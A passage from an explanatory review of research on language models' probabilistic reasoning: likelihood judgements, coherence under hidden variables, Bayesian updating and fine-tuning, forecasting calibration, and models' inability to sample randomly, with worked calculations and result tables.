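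It is less clear that the models are wrong. Kamath and colleagues see the models' avoidance of medium likelihoods as a sign of overconfidence, which other researchers have found in tasks with correct answers. However, some people may have put the slider in the middle to mean "I don't know", and ProbCOPA has no outcomes that could show whether people or models were closer to the truth.

The written reasoning gives some idea of how the models arrive at their numbers. In 90 of the 100 reasoning traces the researchers read, the model considered alternatives to the suggested effect. For example, when estimating how likely the owner of a bicycle with a flat tyre was to pump air into it, Kimi-K2 listed replacing the tube, taking the bike to a shop and leaving the tyre flat as alternatives. Most models wrote longer traces for items on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.50 for Gemini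 3. Trace length was only weakly related to how long people took to answer.

On a sample of 30 items, though, no model's typical answer differed significantly between low and high reasoning effort. Written steps help in the disease problem described earlier because it has numbers to work with. These items have none, and the models may settle on a likelihood early and then write reasons to fit it. The traces can't confirm this, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

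### When people accept an "if"

People also care whether one event is related to another. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, discuss the sentence "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working." Suppose Mark's TV works 95% of the time, whether he is wearing socks or barefoot. The probability that it works given that he is wearing socks is high, but most people find the sentence odd because the socks make no difference. They readily accept that if Mark pulls the plug, the TV will be off.

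The researchers gave 144 such statements to two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and compared the models' ratings with people's from an earlier experiment. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, people's ratings averaged 0.19 for statements whose first half supported the second, −0.25 for irrelevant pairings like the socks, and −0.26 for statements whose halves conflicted. The models also rated the irrelevant and conflicting statements low, but most rated the supported ones lower than people did. With a plain prompt, the averages for supported statements were 0.01 for the smaller Llama model, 0.04 for the larger one, 0.06 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.16 for the larger one.

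With the plain prompt, the larger Llama model's judgements mostly tracked the probability of the second half of the statement given the first, and relevance had almost no effect on them. This is consistent with probability theory but not with how people use "if". Larger models' judgements were not reliably closer to people's, and adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes made the models less sensitive to relevance. The comparison is rough because these models are now old and as few as three people rated some of the statements.

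Orth and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models stated with the probabilities that the models assigned to the words in each sentence. The correlations were only 0.07 to 0.19, so neither measure can be used in place of the other.

AI systems have also had trouble with conditional questions in forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI forecasters. About a year before the article, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions when asked conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They seemed to misunderstand the questions. When the article was written, experts still expected the best human forecasters to do better than AI on conditional questions.

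### Early tests of coherence

Coherence is easier to test than agreement with people, because the rules of probability provide the standard. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England. A model estimated the probability of each event and of various combinations in separate prompts. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers in sums that should equal zero, such as these two:

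P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

Sums with as many positive terms as negative ones averaged near zero. Sums with one extra positive term came out too high, and those with two extra were higher still. People make errors in the same pattern. Larger models' sums came closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths propose that people and models both judge by something like sampling. They draw on a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. According to this theory, a person who wonders how often it rains brings to mind a handful of days, counts the rainy ones, and then adjusts the result towards the middle, since a small sample can easily make an event look more extreme than it is. The average judgement is

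(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where θ is the underlying probability, N is the number of remembered days, and β measures the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose N is 10, β is 1, and the underlying probabilities are 40% for rain, 30% for cold without rain, and 70% for rain or cold. These are coherent because 40 + 30 = 70. The formula turns them into judgements of 41.7%, 33.3% and 66.7%, so the second sum is 41.7 + 33.3 − 66.7 = 8.3 percentage points instead of zero. In the first sum, the adjustments cancel out. The theory also predicts that repeated judgements of the same event should vary most when they are near 50%, and this was true of the models too.

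However, the results don't show that language models sample anything. A model that answered 50% to every question would produce the same kind of error, because 50 + 50 − 50 leaves 50. A rival theory, in which people's samples are simply noisy, also fits, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish it from the Bayesian account. They prefer the Bayesian account partly because predicting the next word can be equivalent to Bayesian inference, but the proof assumes that the order of the data makes no difference. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, points out that changing the order of the examples in a prompt changes a language model's predictions. The later models that took the ProbCOPA test also avoided the middle of the scale, which isn't what we would expect if they adjusted their answers towards it.

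### Coherence when something is hidden

Many judgements depend on a fact that nobody has stated. How far to believe a news report, for instance, depends on whether its source is careful. The rule for such cases is the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Here, z stands for each possible state of the hidden fact. The rule multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of X in that state, then adds up the results.

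Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, uses an example about a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. A newspaper reports that it will stay open, and two other sources have also published reports. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55% of the time. Taken together, the evidence implies a 25.8% chance that the newspaper is careful. If it is, the plant has an 11.4% chance of closing. If it is careless, its reassuring report counts for less, and the chance is 37.4%. The overall probability of closure is therefore

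0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, or 30.7%.

Someone who accepts these four numbers but puts the chance of closure at 40% contradicts themselves. Potash tested seven recent models for such contradictions, partly because a proposed AI system called Scientist AI would depend on probability judgements being consistent. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation so that the model couldn't adjust its answers to fit one another. An item with two hidden states took five conversations: one for the overall probability of closure, two for the probabilities of the states, and two for the probabilities of closure in those states.

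Potash then compared the direct answer, p, with the answer built from the parts, d. The difference between them, called the residual, is in log-odds:

r = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[d / (1 − d)]

The person who answers 40% instead of 30.7% has a residual of 0.41. On the log-odds scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about equal to one from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

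Besides news sources, the items involved machinery faults and claims with several parts, such as who published an author's books and where the publisher was based. Potash replaced the real names in these claims with invented ones to stop models from answering from memory. Some items stated every number, while others used only words like "usually". Every item had an exact correct answer, so Potash could measure coherence and accuracy separately.

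A residual can come from instability instead of contradiction, so Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Suppose the residuals for one item are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. They average zero, and the model is merely unsteady. If they are all 0.3, the model contradicts itself in the same direction however the question is worded. The size of this persistent error across items is

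√(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

where r̄ is an item's average residual over the three wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings. Subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers.

| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent error | Rewording noise | Average error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
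| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with no significant difference between them. On average, their direct answers were within 2 percentage points of those calculated from the component probabilities. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equal average residuals, but GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several of them should help. Gemini's also contradicted one another persistently, which asking again doesn't fix. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and far off on a few. Its persistent error is higher than its average residual because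 the measure of persistent error gives extra weight to large misses.

The estimates of persistent error are rough because they come from only 83 comparisons. The 95% interval excludes zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude Haiku. Opus's estimate is zero, but its interval extends to 0.14, so Opus may not be more consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol in this respect.

All seven models were nearly coherent on news and machinery problems that stated every number. When the problem was a machine with one of three faults, replacing the numbers with words made little difference to most models. The models were least coherent on claims with several parts and only verbal evidence, where the average residual was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On these claims, Haiku and DeepSeek tended to rate the whole as more likely than their answers about the parts implied, which resembles the conjunction fallacy,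 while Gemini tended to rate it as less likely. This difference makes it hard to explain all language models' errors by one human-like habit, such as sampling with a pull towards the middle.

Models can also get a question wrong even when they can give every figure needed to answer it. One item described 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, some of which technicians had charged slowly and some fast. It asked how likely a random battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the success rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly. But most of those came from the older line, whose batteries were more likely to keep their capacity when charged slowly. Weighting each line's success rate by its share of all 300 batteries gives the correct answer, 60.5%. DeepSeek gave the correct shares and success rates when asked for them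 separately.

### Is a coherent model more accurate?

Within each model, less coherent answers were usually less accurate. The correlation between the size of the residual and the error ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers with a residual of 0.1 or less. Potash notes that part of this link is automatic, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The residual is still useful because a user can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

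The residual doesn't show whether a model's direct answer or the one built from the question's parts is more accurate. When the two disagreed strongly, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all items, no model's answers built from parts were closer than its direct answers more than half the time, so breaking a question into parts is not a reliable way to get a better estimate.

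A small residual doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies the law of total probability for two hidden states, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The same model fails the second of Zhu and Griffiths' sums by a wide margin, so a model can pass one test of coherence and fail another. The seven models had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41 even on their most coherent answers. Some of that error comes from how they translated words like "usually" into numbers, which can reasonably differ from Potash's hidden figures.

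Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, while DeepSeek wrote more than 30 times as much and came third. However, these models differ in many other ways, and Potash could not set them all to the same level of effort. Comparing one model's answers to three wordings of the same question is fairer, because the difficulty stays the same. In that comparison, the length of reasoning was almost uncorrelated with coherence (correlations between −0.08 and 0.13). This matches the ProbCOPA result, although neither experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning.

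### Updating on evidence

A reasoner also has to change its probabilities by the right amount when it gets new evidence. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which the customer preferred. The customer never explains why, so the model has to work out their tastes from their choices.

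The researchers compared the models with a program that applies Bayes's rule exactly. The program starts with 624 possible sets of preferences, all equally likely. Each simulated customer always picks the flight that suits them best, so after every choice the program rules out the sets that don't fit and divides the probability equally among the rest. If 208 sets fit the first choice, the probability of each rises from 1 in 624 to 1 in 208. A choice gives more information about the customer's attitude to a single feature, such as price, when the flights differ only in that feature than when they differ in every way.

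After one round, the program picked the customer's favourite among new sets of flights 58% of the time, and after five rounds 81%. Guessing would give 33%. People who did the task improved from 39% to 47%. Most of the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, hardly improved. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. But Llama 3 70B improved more than people did, from 45% to 58%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds.

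Qiu and colleagues then gave three small models further training. One version of each learned to copy an assistant that always knew the customer's favourite flight. Another copied the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. The second kind of training worked better:

| Accuracy after five rounds | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
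| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the program's guesses, even though some were wrong, than from the correct answers. After one round, nobody could know what the customer wanted, so the correct answer was partly a matter of luck from the model's point of view, whereas the program's guess reflected the evidence so far. The benefit carried over to tasks the models had not trained on. In a hotel-booking task, Gemma scored 37% before training, 53% after training on correct answers and 66% after training on the program's guesses. In a shopping task with real products, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%.

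When real people played the customer, the untrained models did well from the start but still didn't improve over the rounds. Most people like cheap flights, so a model can often guess correctly from what people generally prefer. It can therefore seem to have learned about a customer when it has only relied on a stereotype, and it will do worst for customers with unusual tastes.

### What the training changes

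A model trained to copy a Bayesian program doesn't necessarily reason like one. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the inner workings of the same models, mainly Gemma, and counted how often each version made the same recommendation as the program. The version trained on the program did so 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers did so 69% of the time. When the first version didn't match the program, it tended to favour the program's second choice over its last.

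The researchers could also read an estimate of the customer's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models. To test whether the models used this estimate, the researchers replaced it with a different one and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. The model trained on the program scored 77% on this test, while the model trained on correct answers scored 52%. The model trained on correct answers therefore seems to have stored information about the customer but made little use of it.

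A further test fed each model's estimates into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the program rose by only 2 percentage points for the model trained on the program, but by 9 points for the other. Most of the first model's remaining errors therefore came from its estimates rather than from how it used them. The test covered only small models and one artificial task, so larger models may work differently.

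In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate bad estimates from bad choices without looking inside the model. Suppose a forecaster must decide whether to issue a hail warning. A false alarm has a loss of 3, a missed storm has a loss of 7, and the true chance of hail is 40%. The expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for warning and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for staying silent, so the forecaster should warn. A model that estimates 20% and stays silent has an expected loss 1.0 higher than necessary because its estimate was wrong. A model that estimates 40% and stays silent has the same extra loss because it failed to act on a correct estimate. A model that estimates 20% but warns anyway has no extra loss, since its two errors cancel.

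In the researchers' main test, models saw a table of past cases, estimated a probability for a new case, and separately made a decision with stated costs. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning made no costly errors. When the cases had five features, most of the loss came from wrong estimates. Some of these estimates may have been reasonable, because the table did not state the rule behind the outcomes, and the loss fell when the researchers scored the answers by a different rule.

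GPT-5.5 without reasoning had the opposite problem, often failing to choose the action that its own estimate implied, even on simple tables. When the researchers gave it the probability directly, it chose the right action only 87% to 90% of the time, but with medium reasoning it did so reliably. Weighing a known probability against known losses is a calculation, and written reasoning helps with it much more than it did with ProbCOPA's open questions.

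Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether better estimates lead to better decisions. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities, but decisions improved less when the model made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but barely improved the probabilities, as if the model had learned which action to take without learning how likely the event was. Mixing the two kinds of training improved both. Developers who want good estimates and good decisions can't assume that training one will sufficiently improve the other.

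Training can also bring a model closer to both human judgements and the correct answer. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model invent more than 10,000 situations, such as a sports contest with a few known results, and write a program to calculate the probabilities in each. They then trained small Llama and Qwen models on the full range of probabilities instead of a single best answer. Before training, Llama 3 8B tended to favour multiples of ten. After training, the models' estimates were more accurate on new kinds of situation and closer to human judgements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, had larger errors than the untrained Llama. But errors were measured against the programs' answers, so a low error means agreement with the programs' assumptions, and Gemini may sometimes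 have had good reason to differ.

### Calibration in forecasting contests

Forecasts of real events can be tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 70% chance each, about 70 of them should occur. The main contests report accuracy, which depends on both calibration and telling likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who always quotes the average rate can be well calibrated but of little use. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from people with outstanding forecasting records, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. In September 2026, an AI won the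 Metaculus Cup, a large forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Such accuracy would be difficult to reach with badly calibrated forecasts, but it doesn't come from the language models alone. For example, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts and then applies a statistical correction for the models' biases.

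## Can a language model act at random when it should?

Some tasks require a model to produce outcomes with a given probability, rather than only state the probability as a forecaster does. A teacher may want a model to pick students at random, and an agent playing a game may need moves that its opponent can't predict. But when people ask for a random number, models tend to give the same few answers, even though a random number generator picks every token of their output.

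In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) made 200 separate requests to GPT-4o for each of several kinds of random choice. The model answered 42 in 78% of requests for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of requests for one from 1 to 10. It answered heads in 85% of coin flips. When they told it not to pick 42, it avoided that number but answered 37 in 52% of requests.

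Someone who needs one arbitrary number can use 42 as well as any other. The problem appears over many requests, for instance if thousands of people ask the same model to draw a raffle winner.

### Why chance keeps producing the same answer

A language model's answers follow a requested distribution only if its next-token probabilities match that distribution when it answers. The random number generator neither causes nor corrects a mismatch, because it only selects tokens according to those probabilities.

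Suppose a user wants the answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores, so the difference has to be

ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o this task, A's score was 14.75 higher than B's. This gives B a probability of about 1 in 2.5 million, and GPT-4o answered A in all 200 requests. A higher temperature shrinks the difference, but even at 2, the highest setting, B would come up only about once in 1,600 answers. Getting the ratio right would require a temperature of about 17, which would also make many irrelevant tokens likely.

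The instruction did affect GPT-4o's answers. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, it always answered B. Without any percentages, the gap between A and B was only 6.50, so asking for a 70/30 split made the answers less random, as if the larger percentage marked the correct answer. In another test, GPT-4o was told to answer 1 half the time and 5 the other half, and never 2, 3 or 4. It avoided those three numbers, but it also never answered 5.

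GPT-4o could still describe the 70/30 distribution correctly. But a model that can write "70%" after A, which requires putting nearly all its probability on one correct piece of text, may still fail to divide its probability properly between A and B when it samples. The requests are also separate, so the model has no access to its earlier answers and can't switch to B after 20 As in a row.

Reasoning in writing doesn't let a language model act at random, because the model still has to produce the random numbers itself. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. Its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time.

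### Results for other models

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, ranging from a weighted coin to several used mainly by statisticians. Each model supplied 1,000 values per distribution. When each value came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution, and the other passed only on the weighted coin. Models did slightly better when they wrote all 1,000 values in one list. The median model then passed on one of the 15 distributions (7%), and the best passed on six (40%).

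The test is strict enough that, with 1,000 flips, a coin that should land heads 70% of the time fails if it lands heads more than about 74% of the time. But most models missed by much more. With separate requests, seven of the 11 were off by about 30 percentage points on the weighted coin, as a model would be if it always gave the likelier result.

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) used a more lenient test and still found low scores. Its 448 problems include named distributions, short programs with random output, lists to shuffle, and descriptions of chance events, such as how many of six components will fail an inspection. A model answers each problem 100 separate times. It fails a problem only if a correct sampler would match the correct distribution that poorly less than once in 10,000 times. An ordinary random number generator passes every problem. Without written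 reasoning, the best model, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.6%, GPT-4o 23.9%, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 4.7%. On the text and code problems, reasoning raised Nemotron's score by 1.0 percentage point and DeepSeek V3.2's by 3.5.

Jang and colleagues also asked several models for a number from 1 to 100, and the models differed widely:

| Model | Favourite number | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
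| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% |

GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers in 200 answers, compared with GPT-4o's 15, yet it did worse than GPT-4o on UnpredictaBench. A model can give many different answers without giving them in the right proportions. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

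The same weakness affects ordinary writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, and to make the correct answer equally likely to be A, B, C or D. GPT-OSS-120B made C correct 54.6% of the time and A only 4.5%. A student who always chose C would get more than half of its questions right without reading them. GPT-4o made B correct 46.8% of the time and rarely used D.

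### What instruction tuning does to randomness

Base models are usually closer to random than instruction-tuned ones. The most exact evidence comes from *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), which calculates the probability of every possible answer instead of estimating it from repeated answers. To find the probability of 17, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell it by the probability that the model then stops. The stopping probability is included because a model that has written "1" may be about to write "17".

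Ansari studied small open models with up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In all 15 pairs where both the base and tuned versions gave usable answers, the tuned version chose numbers less evenly. Ansari measured unevenness as the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, this share rose from 13.5% to 96.6% in Gemma 3 4B, whose tuned version almost always answered 17. The smallest increase, from 14.5% to 26.0%, was in SmolLM2 1.7B.

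The two versions didn't get quite the same prompt, because base models don't reliably follow requests and needed two worked examples first. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the model. They took the changes that instruction tuning had made to Qwen 2.5's parameters and applied them to the base model a quarter at a time. The average mismatch with the requested distributions, calculated the same way as Ansari's measure, rose from 20% with no tuning to 46% with all of it. When they scaled the changes up to 125%, the mismatch reached 52%.

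More training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen 2.5 with much more training on code, but no instruction tuning, matched the requested distributions about as well as the original base model. But in OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy after each training stage, the mismatch grew from 24% in the base model to 32% after training on example answers, 41% after training on preferences, and 44% after training that rewards correct answers.

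Tuning may make models less random partly because a model loses no reward by repeating one acceptable answer. Jang and colleagues suggest grading groups of answers instead of single ones, but they haven't tried it. Rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B also became less random after tuning that its developers describe as training on examples alone. Some of the problem also exists before tuning. The base models that Jang and colleagues tested failed on the more complicated distributions too, and the base models that Ansari tested gave the first and last numbers in a range only 30% to 60% as often as those in between.

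### Are people any better?

People have favourite numbers too. Ansari cites the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who pooled answers from 1,770 people and found that 28.4% chose 7 when asked to name a number from 0 to 9. They suggested that people want an answer that looks spontaneous. That rules out 0 and 1 because they are too close to the end of the range, and 5 because it is in the middle. Of the remaining digits, only 7 is neither even nor a multiple of 3.

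Most of Ansari's tuned models also favoured 7 when choosing from 1 to 10, and they almost never gave the first or last number of any range. But they also avoided round numbers, which Kubovy and Psotka's explanation doesn't cover. When choosing from 1 to 30, the typical tuned model gave 10 and 20 only 6% as often as uniform random choice would, while the typical base model gave them slightly more often than uniform random choice would. The models had no common favourite over larger ranges. Tuning moved Gemma 3 4B's favourite from 5 to 17 but Qwen3 1.7B's from 17 to 15.

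Each of the 1,770 people answered only once, so these figures don't show that a person is more random than a model. Someone asked to name a digit 200 times might also repeat a few favourites. A sequence of choices from one person is a fairer comparison, and in such sequences people and early models made similar mistakes.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested models of the GPT-3.5 generation by having them write sequences of 50 coin flips. The main model produced roughly the requested proportion of tails, but it switched between heads and tails too often and avoided long runs. A fair coin lands the same way at least five times in a row in about four out of five sequences of that length. When the prompt gave the chance of tails as exactly 50%, the model mostly alternated heads and tails, so the researchers used 51% to show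 how it handled a nearly fair coin.

People also expect too much alternation. The sequences TTHTHHTH and HTTTTTTT each have a 1 in 256 chance of coming up in eight fair flips, but most people think the first looks more random. One explanation is that people remember only the last few flips and try to keep them balanced. Bigelow and colleagues turned this into a simple rule:

chance of tails next = 2p − x

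Here, p is the coin's stated chance of tails and x is the share of tails in the last five flips. The rule limits the result to between 0 and 1. If p is 50% and four of the last five flips were tails, the rule gives the next flip a 20% chance of tails. This rule, which expresses the gambler's fallacy, matched GPT-3.5's sequences better than a real coin did, although GPT-3.5 also repeated some longer patterns that the rule doesn't explain.

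The cause may still differ from the cause in people. GPT-3.5 could read every flip it had already written, so a short memory is a less natural explanation for its habit. It may have picked up the habit from sequences that people wrote. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose digits from 0 to 9. When the model could see all its earlier choices, they became fairly even overall, but it tended to move away from the digit it had just given.

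### Ways to get a random answer

The simplest remedy is to let the model state the probabilities and have an ordinary program make the draw. Jang and colleagues tested this on five distributions, and the results were never more than 5% off. The method is less accurate when the model has to estimate the distribution itself. On 100 questions from real opinion surveys, GPT-4o's estimates of how people would answer had an average mismatch of 22%, compared with 46% when GPT-4o answered as 100 imaginary people, one at a time. On 20 of the questions, GPT-4o made 50 attempts for each pairing of person and question, and in 57% of the pairings it gave the same answer every time.

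A model with a code tool can run a random number generator, but the results can still repeat. A generator produces the same results each time it starts from the same number, called a seed. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models wrote reasonable code but didn't set a seed. The system that ran the code appeared to restart from a fixed seed for every request, so the answers repeated. The answers improved when the researchers told the models to take the seed from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed this instruction well, while Gemini 2.5 sometimes left the seed out. Even with time-based seeds, requests that arrive at almost the same moment can get the same seed and therefore the same answer.

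Models can also carry out a random number generator's calculations in text. Given the code and a seed, Qwen3-8B worked out the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3% of the time. This takes a lot of text for one digit, and models made mistakes with a more complicated generator that multiplies very large numbers. Someone also has to supply a new seed for each request, because models that choose their own seeds also pick some more often than others.

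It is easier for a model to use a random number it is given than to produce randomness itself. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B had to choose from seven colours using the number 0.639. It multiplied this by 7 to get 4.47, dropped the decimals, and chose purple, which was number 4 on the list when counting from zero. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this well enough to pass a statistical test.

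Asking for many values at once (batch generation) works better than separate requests because the model can use what it has already written to balance the list. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of 20 values, the proportions were only about 3% off on average. But the values came out in nearly the same order every time, so one list largely predicted the next. Gu and colleagues found a list from Gemini 2.5 Pro that repeated every 10 values. Very long lists are also less accurate. In Zhao and colleagues' test of two models, accuracy fell steadily beyond 1,000 values. Batch generation doesn't make an answer hard to guess, but it may be good enough for spreading the correct answers of a short quiz evenly, especially if a program shuffles the list afterwards.

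Raising the temperature helps only if a model already gives some probability to other answers. On UnpredictaBench's text and code problems, Nemotron's score rose from 5.2% at a temperature of 0.1 to 39.6% at 1.2. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures as high as 10 on much simpler tasks, but the models still failed and increasingly gave answers in the wrong format.

### When an opponent is watching

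In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any predictable habit. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The only safe plan is to choose at random, giving each move a one-in-three chance. Game theorists call a plan that assigns probabilities to moves a mixed strategy.

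A player who uses rock, paper and scissors equally often can still be predictable. If the player never repeats a move, much like the coin sequences that alternate too often, the move after rock must be paper or scissors. The opponent can then safely play scissors, which beats paper and ties with scissors. The same strategy works after every move, so the opponent wins half the rounds and never loses.

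Gu and colleagues tested a similar situation with a security agent that can inspect one of four servers at a time. If the agent chooses evenly and at random, an attacker who picks one server succeeds 75% of the time and can't improve on that. The researchers told three Gemini models to give each server an equal chance and made 1,024 separate requests to each model. They calculated how often an attacker would succeed by always choosing the server that the model inspected least. The result was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always inspected server B or C, which left A and D practically unguarded.

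An agent with a reliable random number generator could avoid this, but only if it used the generator at the right time. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested whether models know when to act at random, separately from whether they can produce random numbers. In the test game, two players each have seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. Every round, both choose a horse they haven't used yet, and the faster one wins a point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is safe because no opponent can expect to beat it. Before each choice, the program privately offered each model a randomly selected horse, which the model could accept or ignore.

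The weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, mostly ignored the offer, even when the prompt explained that random choice was optimal. Doubao kept playing its fastest horse early. The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted the offer much more often after this explanation, especially when playing one another. This shows that they could act on the advice, but not that they would have recognised the need for randomness without it. When the game was presented as a Chinese tale about clever horse racing, even the stronger models sometimes reverted to fixed plans. o4-mini first suggested that random choice was best, then reasoned that the answer might be more complicated.

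The stronger models also randomised less against weaker opponents, which was sensible because random play protects a player from exploitation but doesn't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. The best reply to someone who always plays rock, for example, is to always play paper. Yang's measure can miss random play because it counts how often a model took the horse on offer. A model that ignored the offer and picked its own horse at random would look as if it had followed a fixed plan.

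## How do models choose between risky options?

Researchers have given language models many choices like one between a sure $3,500 and an 80% chance of $5,000, to find out whether models treat probabilities as people do. The payoffs and odds are stated, and unlike in a competitive game, there is no opponent to give the model a reason to be unpredictable. Some researchers report that models pick the option with the higher average payoff, while others find that models have the same biases as people, or even stronger ones.

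### Expected value and prospect theory

The 80% chance of $5,000 has an expected value of 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000, which is $500 more than the sure $3,500, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would gamble. Refusing can also be rational, because an extra dollar usually matters less to people the more they already have. Expected utility theory therefore averages what each outcome is worth to the person instead of the money itself. If that worth rises with the square root of the amount, the gamble scores 0.8 × √5,000 = 56.6 and the sure payment scores √3,500 = 59.2, so this person should take the sure payment.

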